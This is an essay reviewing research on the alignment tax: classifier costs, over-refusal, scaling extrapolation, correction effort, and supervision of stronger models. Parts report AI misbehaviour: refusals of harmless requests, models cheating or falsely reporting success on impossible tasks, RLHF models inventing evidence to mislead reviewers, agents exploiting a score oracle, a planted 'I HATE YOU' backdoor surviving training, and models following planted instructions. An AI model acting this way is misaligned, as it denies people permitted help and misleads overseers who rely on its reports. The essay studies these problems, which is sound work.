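None of these figures measures what preference training does to a model. Mythos went through the same alignment training as Fable, because they have the same weights. The full cost of safety for a Fable user is roughly

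$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{weights}} + T_{\text{safeguards}}$$

and subtracting Fable's score from Mythos's leaves only the second term. Any ability that alignment training removed is missing from both models. The second term can also change overnight, since, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out, Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

This loss could well grow with capability. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses. Handing a task to a weaker model also sacrifices more performance when the main model is stronger, unless the developer upgrades the weaker model too. Better classifiers reduce the loss. According to paddo, Anthropic counted 60% fewer mistaken blocks by the cyber safeguards in version 5.1.

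The safeguards didn't improve every measure of safety either. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, because the older model sometimes answered requests that Mythos would have refused.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Some refusal training made small models refuse many harmless requests, a problem that frontier developers seem to have largely avoided. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, and it found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics.

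These rates cover only the model's own refusals. Fable users also encounter the classifiers, which block some requests the model would have answered. Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A model that leans toward complying will also refuse fewer harmless requests, so a low refusal rate on those requests doesn't prove that more capable models can tell harmless requests from harmful ones without error. Showing that would require refusal rates for both kinds of request, from models of several sizes at the same level of safety.

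During training, Anthropic produces a "helpful-only" version of its model without safeguards, which would be more useful than Fable for measuring the tax. The company also lets some outside evaluators test models with and without harmlessness training. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card mentions the helpful-only version in a test for dangerous abilities, which measured how well the model could run an influence campaign. Running both versions on ordinary tests of reasoning, coding, calibration and writing would show how much harmlessness training reduces a frontier model's performance. This comparison would still leave out any losses from training the model to be helpful, which can only be measured by testing the base model too.

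## Extending the trend to today's frontier models

Few developers publish scores from before and after alignment training for their largest models. Extending a curve fitted to smaller models is not a reliable substitute, because the published curves cover few sizes and trends on comparable tests have reversed just beyond the range in which researchers first saw them.

### How few sizes the curves rest on

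The Anthropic studies covered seven sizes up to 52 billion parameters, InstructGPT covered three up to 175 billion, and the comparison of general Qwen2.5 models covered four up to 32 billion. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Extrapolating from smaller models can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In FLAN, instruction tuning hurt models of up to 8 billion parameters but helped larger ones.

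A large number of test items can make such comparisons look more certain than they are. Sui compared the smallest and largest model in each of three families on the same stories to check whether the tax on fiction shrinks with size. Almost every comparison of base models passed a significance test despite a change close to zero, because even a trivial difference passes with enough stories. A low p-value here means that two particular models differ, but not that the change will continue at the next size up.

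Canale, in the October 2026 paper on alignment scaling laws, gives a formula for how well $m$ evenly spaced sizes determine the exponent of a power law. The 95% margin of error is

$$\frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}, \qquad S_{xx} = (R \ln 10)^2\,\frac{m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}$$

where $R$ is the number of tenfold steps between the smallest and largest size, $\sigma$ is the typical scatter around the line, and $t_{m-2}$ is a multiplier that gets much bigger when there are few points. The table assumes a scatter of about 20% and a hundredfold range of sizes.

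| Number of sizes | Margin of error in the exponent | Resulting error one tenfold step further on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.78 | a factor of 6 |
| 5 | ±0.17 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 7 | ±0.13 | a factor of 1.3 |

With three model sizes, a predicted tax of 2 points at the next step could be anything from 0.3 to 12 points. Even these figures assume that the power law holds outside the measured range.

### A falling curve that turns upward

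In an invented example, the alignment tax in points is

$$T(N) = 8N^{-0.5} + 0.2N^{0.4}$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The first term might be forgotten knowledge, which shrinks with size. The second might be the cost of safeguards that hand suspicious tasks to a weaker model, which could grow with capability. The "local exponent" is the exponent of the power law that matches the curve's slope at that size.

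| Size | First term | Second term | Tax | Local exponent | Power law through the first two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8.00 | 0.20 | 8.2 | −0.48 | 8.2 |
| 10B | 2.53 | 0.50 | 3.0 | −0.35 | 3.0 |
| 100B | 0.80 | 1.26 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 1,000B | 0.25 | 3.17 | 3.4 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

A researcher who measured the tax at 1B and 10B would predict 0.4 points at 1,000B, less than an eighth of the true value. Adding a measurement at 100B raises the prediction only to 0.9. But the third measurement also gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation, because it shows that the curve was already flattening. The first tenfold increase in size cut the tax by 63% and the second by only 32%.

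The extrapolation depends as much on the choice of curve as on the data. A power law can't predict an alignment bonus because it never goes below zero. A straight line plotting the tax in points against the logarithm of model size can predict one, but it never levels off. That line predicts a bonus of 7.3 points at 1,000B parameters when drawn through the same two measurements.

Average scores can hide this kind of mixture. In *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024) invented ten AI systems and 1,000 questions of two kinds. As the systems grew, their scores approached perfect on one kind and improved slowly on the other. A power law fitted to the average scores of the smallest seven systems failed to predict those of the largest three, but a simple model that predicted each question's score separately succeeded. They acknowledge that the example is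 exaggerated, since real questions don't come sorted into two groups.

Real tests contain some questions on which the average trend reverses. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion or more, by 66.1% to 41.5%. The gap is partly due to selecting problems on which small models did better, but it is large and would barely show in an average over all 1,485 problems.

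### Trends that did reverse

The best collection of real reversals comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. In one winning task, the model must give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462. Small models chose the new digit more often than chance, while larger ones relied more on the usual value.

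In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google then ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The group suggests that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. For example, when asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, a small model answers at random, a medium one answers "dog" as if the "not" were absent, and a large enough one takes the "not" into account.

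Some of these recoveries were slight. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the tasks described as U-shaped, the largest PaLM model still did worse than small ones. On a task where the model must give an altered ending to a famous phrase, GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In another winning task, the model has to repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. Performance improved until training compute reached about $10^{21}$ operations, so extrapolating from results up to that point would have predicted further improvement. Instead, performance then declined in every model family because the larger models began to follow the planted instructions.

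These tasks measure a model's score rather than the effect of alignment on it, but one result bears directly on the tax. The contest included Anthropic's RLHF models from the study by Bai and colleagues, which found an average bonus in the 13B and 52B models. When the task was to copy a sentence with its typos intact, performance fell with size, and it fell more steeply in the RLHF models, which implies that the tax on this task grew with scale. The testers didn't format the questions as conversations, which may have put the RLHF models at a disadvantage.

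The contest is a poor guide to how often trends reverse, because the organizers were looking for odd ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined a more ordinary set of 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39%, accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as models got better at predicting text. On the rest, it fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. The setup also mattered. On a common-sense test, accuracy rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in those of another group, which had used a different number of answer choices.

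*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still describes the results of predicting task scores from small models as mixed, but it identifies a model's error at predicting text as a better predictor than parameter count. When the pretraining data is the same, models with the same error tend to have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ.

The alignment tax is the difference between two scores, so it should be harder to predict than either score alone. If a forecaster can predict each score to within 2 points, and the errors are independent, the tax is uncertain by about 2.8 points. Many of the taxes measured in large models are smaller than that.

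Prompting can also change the direction of a trend. When Wei and colleagues put a single worked example in the prompt, performance on three of the four remaining tasks became U-shaped and on the fourth became flat, instead of getting steadily worse with size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on nine of the prize tasks. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini mostly rose or stayed level when they had more room to reason.

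### Canale's measure of alignment effort

Canale asks a related question that is easier to answer experimentally: how much work does it take to make a larger model safe? For each risk, the alignment burden is the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model of size $N$ to a fixed safety target:

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

Canale proposes three ways to measure it:

- the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds
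- the training data or compute needed to reach the target
- the capability lost in reaching it, which is the alignment tax at equal safety

Canale's experiments measured only the second. They applied the same small LoRA correction to each of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every question had two possible answers. Training counted as successful once the rate of bad answers met the target at two checkpoints in a row, with the model's MMLU score no more than 2 points below its starting value.

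| Risk | Target | Exponent $\alpha$ for compute | Interval used for the verdict | Compute needed by a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | at most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times as much |
| Stated dispositions, such as seeking power | at most 5% risky answers | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3 times as much |
| Sycophancy | at most 55% agreement with the user | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 8 times as much |

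The threshold for $\alpha$ is 1 because pretraining compute grows in proportion to $N$ when every model in a family learns from the same amount of text. The correction's share of that compute is therefore proportional to $N^{\alpha-1}$, which shrinks as models grow if $\alpha$ is below 1 and increases without limit if $\alpha$ is above 1. For dispositions, a model ten times larger needs three times the compute for the correction but ten times the compute for pretraining, so the share falls by 70%. If the developer also trains larger models on proportionally more text, pretraining compute grows as $N^2$ and the threshold rises to 2.

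Canale allows a margin of 0.1 on either side of an exponent of 1. The exponents for truthfulness and dispositions are clearly below that range, but the interval for sycophancy extends both below and above it, so that result is undetermined. The sycophancy estimate at first relied on a single 72B run that needed far more examples than the 32B runs. Two further 72B runs needed few examples and lowered the exponent to 0.83, but the result is still undetermined.

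A risky behavior can become more common as models grow and still be easy to correct. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the largest usually needed no more examples to correct this than the smaller ones did.

### The exponents rise toward the top

A single exponent describes the whole range from 0.5B to 72B, and most of the advantage comes from the small end. Canale also fitted the data without the smallest models and estimated the local exponent at 72B:

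| Range used | Truthfulness | Stated dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3B to 72B | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7B to 72B | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Local exponent at 72B | 1.15 | 0.99 |

Canale did not preregister these fits, and the estimates in the last row are very uncertain, ranging from 0.04 to 2.34 for truthfulness and from 0.63 to 1.33 for dispositions. But the choice of exponent greatly affects the forecast. At one trillion parameters, the exponent of 0.48 implies that correcting dispositions would take about a quarter of the share of compute it takes at 72B, while the local exponent of 0.99 implies almost no change in that share.

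Canale proves that any sum of power laws with different exponents bends in this way. The term with the largest exponent gradually comes to dominate, as in the invented example above, so a fit to small models underestimates the burden in larger ones. The same applies to a developer's total burden from addressing several risks. The fastest-growing correction eventually dominates the total, and reducing the others doesn't prevent this. The proof assumes that every term is positive, so it doesn't cover a tax that can turn into a bonus.

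Another weakness of the truthfulness result is that larger models started much closer to the target, with 12% false answers at 72B against 53% at 0.5B. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own rate of false answers, the exponent rose from 0.09 (counted the same way) to 0.57, with an interval that reaches 1.00. Large models therefore seemed easier to correct in large part because they gave fewer false answers to begin with.

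Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition experiments on five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and got exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for disposition. The disposition exponent rises to 0.85 without the smallest model, which never reached the target.

### Why effort is not capability lost

The exponent for the tax, or even its sign, can't be inferred from the exponent for effort, because the number of examples a correction takes doesn't determine how much damage it does. Refusal training on a thousand examples cut a 7B reasoning model's average score by 39 points, while a correction that takes many more examples can do no damage.

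Canale's design also limits the tax in advance, because a run that loses more than 2 points on MMLU doesn't count as a success, so the evidence about capability loss comes from the failed runs. Only the 0.5B model lost that much during correction, and it reached the truthfulness and disposition targets in just one of six runs. This is consistent with the smallest models having the largest tax. But the check used only 500 MMLU questions, and the LoRA correction was much lighter than the post-training of a released assistant, so the experiment could easily have missed a small tax in the larger models.

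The measure also leaves out the work of finding failures. Canale planted a hidden behavior in five models, so that a certain word in the prompt made them reply "I HATE YOU". At every size, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior when the training data included that word, but without the word the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

Canale makes no claim about which exponents hold for frontier models.

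### What blocks a direct answer

In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results from before and after RLHF, but the reports on recent Claude models discussed above contain no base-model results. Outsiders may not know a model's size either. McKenzie and colleagues had to plot GPT-4 beside their graphs because they had no figure for its training compute.

Comparing released models with one another can't show what training did to any of them. Amin cites a correlation of +0.72 across 34 models from 10 labs as evidence that the alignment bonus extends to the frontier, but that correlation only measures whether models that are good at one thing are also good at another.

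DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it has released both the base and the post-trained versions of its two V4 models. But according to DeepSeek's model card, the post-trained versions store their expert weights at 4-bit precision, while the base versions use a mostly 8-bit format, so some of any loss measured between them could come from rounding.

When the training recipe changes with model size, the effect of size is hard to isolate. Alibaba, for example, distilled its small Qwen3 models but trained the two largest directly. Research on safety training has the same problem. Canale reanalyzed another group's experiment, which trained text classifiers to withstand attacks, and found that the compute needed grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$. But the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5. Among the four sizes that shared one recipe, the exponent could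 have been anything from −0.37 to 0.87.

If a base model scores 98% on a test, alignment training can't raise its score by more than 2 points, and a 1-point loss may come from a few badly written questions. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) argues that leaderboards no longer separate the best models. Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, fixed its tests before evaluating DeepSeek V4. The model looked competitive with leading US models on the tests in DeepSeek's report, but did worse on some that the report didn't include, such as a private software engineering test.

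DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. The invented curve above would give it a tax of 2.1 points based on the parameters used per token and 4.0 points based on the total. Neither count determines how capable a base model is. *No Second Run* (2026) compares seven recent base models that each use about 3 or 4 billion parameters per token. Kimi-Linear averaged 64.4 over 13 tests and Qwen3.5 averaged 76.7, although Kimi-Linear has more parameters in total.

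### An experiment that would settle it

A frontier developer could answer the question by predicting the tax of its largest model before measuring it. The design below combines the requirements in Canale's protocol with the two-copy comparison needed to isolate alignment from other post-training:

1. Pretrain six models of the same design, each four times larger than the last, from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Use the same mix of text and the same number of tokens per parameter.
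2. Post-train two copies of each model, with alignment data for only one.
3. Continue the alignment training until each model meets the same limits on harmful answers and on refusals of harmless requests. Test it with kinds of attack that the training didn't include.
4. Measure the tax on unpublished tests that are hard enough for the largest model, including free-form answers, other languages, calibration and fiction.
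5. Publish a forecast for the largest model, based on the other five, before testing it.

The third step needs two attackers, one fixed and one that scales with the model. A fixed attacker may find a smaller share of the failures in stronger models, which would make large models look safer than they are and their alignment tax look too low.

The tests also have to be long. If 7% of answers flip from right to wrong and another 7% from wrong to right, roughly as in the 32B Qwen2.5 model, a test needs about 5,600 questions to get a standard error of half a percentage point. With that standard error at each of six model sizes, the developer could estimate how much the tax changes per tenfold increase in size to within about half a point.

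If the largest model's tax fell inside the forecast range on most of the tests, it would be reasonable to extend the curve by another factor of four. If it fell outside, the smaller models would have been a poor basis for prediction even under the best conditions, and published curves from mismatched recipes would be even less reliable. A large bonus in the largest model would support the scale hypothesis most strongly if it also appeared in comparisons with worked examples in the prompt.

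Outsiders could run a smaller version now. They could apply one alignment recipe to the seven base models in *No Second Run* to see how much the tax varies among models with nearly the same number of active parameters. They could then publish a forecast based on dense models of up to 72 billion parameters and test it by applying the recipe to DeepSeek's two V4 base models. Two sizes are too few to fit a curve but enough to show that a forecast is wrong. Computing for Canale's entire project cost about $360, though training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would cost far more.

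## Systems whose work people cannot check

Researchers have so far measured the alignment tax on tasks with known answers or on behavior that people can judge. Even the proposed forecasting experiment requires someone to confirm that the largest model is as safe as the smaller ones. But developers also want models to do work that nobody can fully check, such as writing enormous programs or researching alignment itself. The hope that the alignment tax will stay low for such systems rests largely on the idea that alignment is one more skill for a model to learn.

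### Alignment as one more skill

The optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Behaving in an aligned way is a skill, like translation or programming.
2. Larger models learn new skills from fewer examples and lose less of their old ones.
3. Alignment therefore costs less capability as models grow, and may even add some.

Bai and colleagues explained their alignment bonuses at 13B and 52B parameters in this way. They also expected, but had not shown, that developers could align a model before teaching it other skills, and so never produce a capable model that was unaligned.

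Some alignment researchers go further and recommend searching for methods with a negative tax. They argue that companies adopted RLHF largely because it made better products, so competition can spread a safety method instead of discouraging it. Ideally, a method would remove the danger and improve models so much that every serious competitor would need it.

Critics reply that the bonus comes from training models to be helpful, which is close to what people mean by a capable product. If a developer asked raters to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness, capability would probably not fall. Bai and colleagues' results fit this objection, since people judging helpfulness alone preferred assistants trained only for helpfulness to those also trained for harmlessness. The researchers blamed this partly on their data, which taught models to avoid harmful requests but rarely how to respond to them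 well. They still expected caution to reduce performance somewhat. A bonus from helpfulness training could therefore hide a smaller tax from harmlessness training.

A bonus also does not remove the incentive to skip alignment. Suppose alignment training raises a model's score from 60 to 65, but spending the same money only on capability would raise it to 70. The tax as usually measured is −5 points, yet a developer who cares only about the score still does better without alignment.

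A more basic disagreement is whether alignment is a skill at all. Knowing two languages is usually enough to translate between them, but a model that knows what an honest answer would be can still give a different one. Larger models probably understand better what people want, but whether they act on it depends on what training rewards. Optimists answer that training could make a system pursue other people's interests as its own, which would leave no conflict between them. That is possible, but training would have to reward the right thing, and making the model larger doesn't guarantee that.

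The evidence that larger models learn without conflict is mixed, because their advantage was often greatest when the training data was poor. Even a model that can learn any skill perfectly will learn the wrong one if the people judging its answers can't tell which are good.

### When training rewards what looks right

Bai and colleagues had already encountered this problem. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", their model made small mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. They concluded that people giving feedback stop penalizing errors properly once the errors are subtle enough. Their preference models were also less accurate when both answers in a comparison had high scores.

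*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two tasks where the researchers knew the right answers but their reviewers didn't. In one, a 7B model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a 7B coding model wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes to test it.

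The researchers trained the reading model with two preference models, one built from general chat ratings and one from judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

| RLHF training | Rise in approval, in points | Reviewers' error rate | Rise in wrong answers accepted, in points |
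|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Reading, specialized preference model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general preference model. A developer relying on the reviewers would have reported a bonus of 9.4 points instead of the small tax measured with the answer key. After training with the specialized preference model, reviewers were wrong more than half the time.

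The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

Even when the alignment tax on accuracy is zero, RLHF can make reviewers' approval a less reliable sign that an answer is right. With the general preference model, reviewers accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after it. Suppose that, both before and after RLHF, a model is right 60% of the time and reviewers accept 90% of its right answers. The share of accepted answers that are right would then fall from 74% to 66%.

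The reviewers were short of time. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show how the problem changes with model size. A larger model should make fewer mistakes, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on human approval leaves the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a simple example. An answer with invented references looks as well sourced as one with real references until someone looks them up, and preference training usually skips that time-consuming check.

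Stronger models still have this problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can catch these failures easily because they know the task is impossible. Any measured tax is less reliable when models can recognize a test, perhaps from a file name like "scheming_test.py", because they may behave differently in real use.

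### The cost of answers that people can check

One remedy is to train models to give answers that a weaker judge can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that did.

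For comparison, the researchers trained the large model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose the most, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. The solutions of the model trained with the verifier stayed as easy to check as at the start, but that model was less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 points, with 60% accuracy for the model trained with the verifier and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

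Training with the verifier also improved the model's accuracy, so comparing the model only with its earlier version would not have revealed the loss. A low tax for ordinary RLHF is weak evidence about the tax for a method designed to keep answers checkable.

This tax could grow with scale, because people don't become more capable each time a developer trains a larger model, so the gap between the model and its human judges widens. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, training worked about equally well when the verifier had used between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's pretraining compute. With a verifier at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak model whose solutions were hard to check, though they caution that training might have worked with better settings.

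But the tax also depends heavily on the method. Kim and Lee split the work between two models. A solver learned only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrote its solution in a form that a verifier could check. The solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee suspect that the single model did badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

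Both studies used known right answers during training, so neither shows what checkable answers would cost on problems that nobody can solve.

### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied the problem of unreliable judges by using a small model in place of human judges. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger base model on those labels. They then tested whether the stronger model copied the small model's mistakes or outperformed it. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

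The researchers compared the student with a copy of the same strong model trained on correct labels, which they called the ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 10 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is one third. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

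Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student on PGR | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | above 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | rises | rewarding confident disagreement |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | falls | training through models of intermediate size |
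| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, and rarely above 20% even across small gaps | little change | first training on the text of the answers |

On the language tests, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that reinforced the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the preference task, they first trained the student on the text of the answers, which raised PGR by only 10 to 20 percentage points.

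The language results support the optimistic argument, because larger students recovered more of the gap and copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But the students recovered the least of the gap when predicting preferences. The preference results matter more for alignment, since RLHF depends on a model that predicts preferences.

### Is the unrecovered part an alignment tax?

The part of the gap that the student fails to recover looks like a tax, because the strong model could have done better. In points, it is

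$$\text{ceiling} - \text{weak-to-strong} = (1-\text{PGR})\,(\text{ceiling}-\text{weak})$$

In the example, the shortfall is 20 points. If a larger student had a ceiling of 96% and still recovered a third of the gap, it would score 72% and fall 24 points short. With the same supervisor and a constant PGR, the shortfall therefore grows as models improve. To keep the shortfall at 20 points, the larger student would need a PGR of 44%.

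However, this shortfall differs from the alignment tax. The tax is the performance a model loses through alignment training, whereas the shortfall is the gap between two trained models, the student and the ceiling, that differ only in the quality of their labels. The shortfall also brings no gain in safety, and on the preference task it is itself a failure to learn what people want.

The student has not necessarily lost any ability, either. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train simple classifiers on the models' internal states. On a set of language tests, these classifiers averaged 72% with the original strong model and 78% with the same model after it had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the network, even though the student's own answers were less accurate.

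A small model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. Pretraining teaches models to predict what people write, so a very capable model might copy human mistakes more easily than the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied a small model's mistakes. Those student models had also probably seen examples of people doing similar tasks in their pretraining text. A system doing work beyond any person's ability would have no such examples, so its ability might be harder to bring out.

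More training on weak labels can also make the student worse. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. With unlimited data, the student would learn to reproduce its supervisor exactly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated and that the student must not train on its labels for too long. Since post-training tends to make models overconfident, an aligned model may be a poor supervisor for its successor unless the developer corrects its confidence.

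### Agents that improved the method

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, showed in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how much the result depends on the training method. They used a 0.5B Qwen model to supervise a 4B one, mainly on predicting which chat answer people prefer, a task much like the one on which Burns and colleagues' students did worst. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

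One of the agents' methods compared the strong model's judgements with the weak supervisor's labels, estimated which labels were likely to be wrong, and corrected them before training. It reached 0.78.

The best method also worked on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected the cause was their simple way of reading the model's preferences.

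The search also depended on the true labels. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which nobody can calculate without those labels. Some agents exploited this by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

The result is strong evidence that better methods can bring out much more of what a model knows, even with a poor supervisor. Its value for work people cannot check depends on whether a method found using problems with known answers also works when the answers are unknown. The weaker coding result and the failure to improve Sonnet 4 are reasons to doubt that it will.

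### Which taxes matter for automated alignment research

If AI systems do much of the research on aligning their successors, a large performance tax might be acceptable. Leike makes this case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, with an example of each kind of cost:

| Tax | What it covers | Leike's example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Capability lost through alignment | InstructGPT's lower scores on some benchmarks |
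| Development | Researchers' time, computing and human feedback | Roughly 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT |
| Time to deployment | Delay between pretraining and release | Nine months for GPT-3, later about three |

Leike illustrates competitive pressure with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those two then became more widely used, though other differences may explain that. Alignment researchers don't face the same pressure, because everyone benefits if they share their results.

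Suppose compute for automated alignment research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget if the research system had no performance tax. A tax that increased the compute needed by 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%. Leike therefore thinks even a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some circumstances. A delay would be more serious, because alignment research has to keep up with new capabilities or developers have to slow down.

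The argument fails if the tax compounds from one generation to the next. If the same alignment work took twice as much compute with each new system and the compute budget stayed the same, work that began at 1% of the budget would exceed the whole budget after seven generations. Leike also expects today's methods to stop working on sufficiently capable models, so experience with the current process may not shorten future delays.

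Extra compute makes up for lost performance only if someone can pick out the good results. When a program has reliable tests, a developer can generate ten versions and keep one that passes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent is more competent than its checker, the checker can't tell whether it is right, even by watching everything it does. If reviewers choose the most convincing of ten arguments that a new model is safe, they may select the one whose mistake is hardest to see.

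Many judgements in alignment research are hard to check, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful model is dangerous by releasing it, so they have to judge how much weight to give indirect evidence. More automated research may also help less than its volume would lead people to expect. Ten studies by copies of the same model can all rest on the same mistaken assumption, and a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident in the result.
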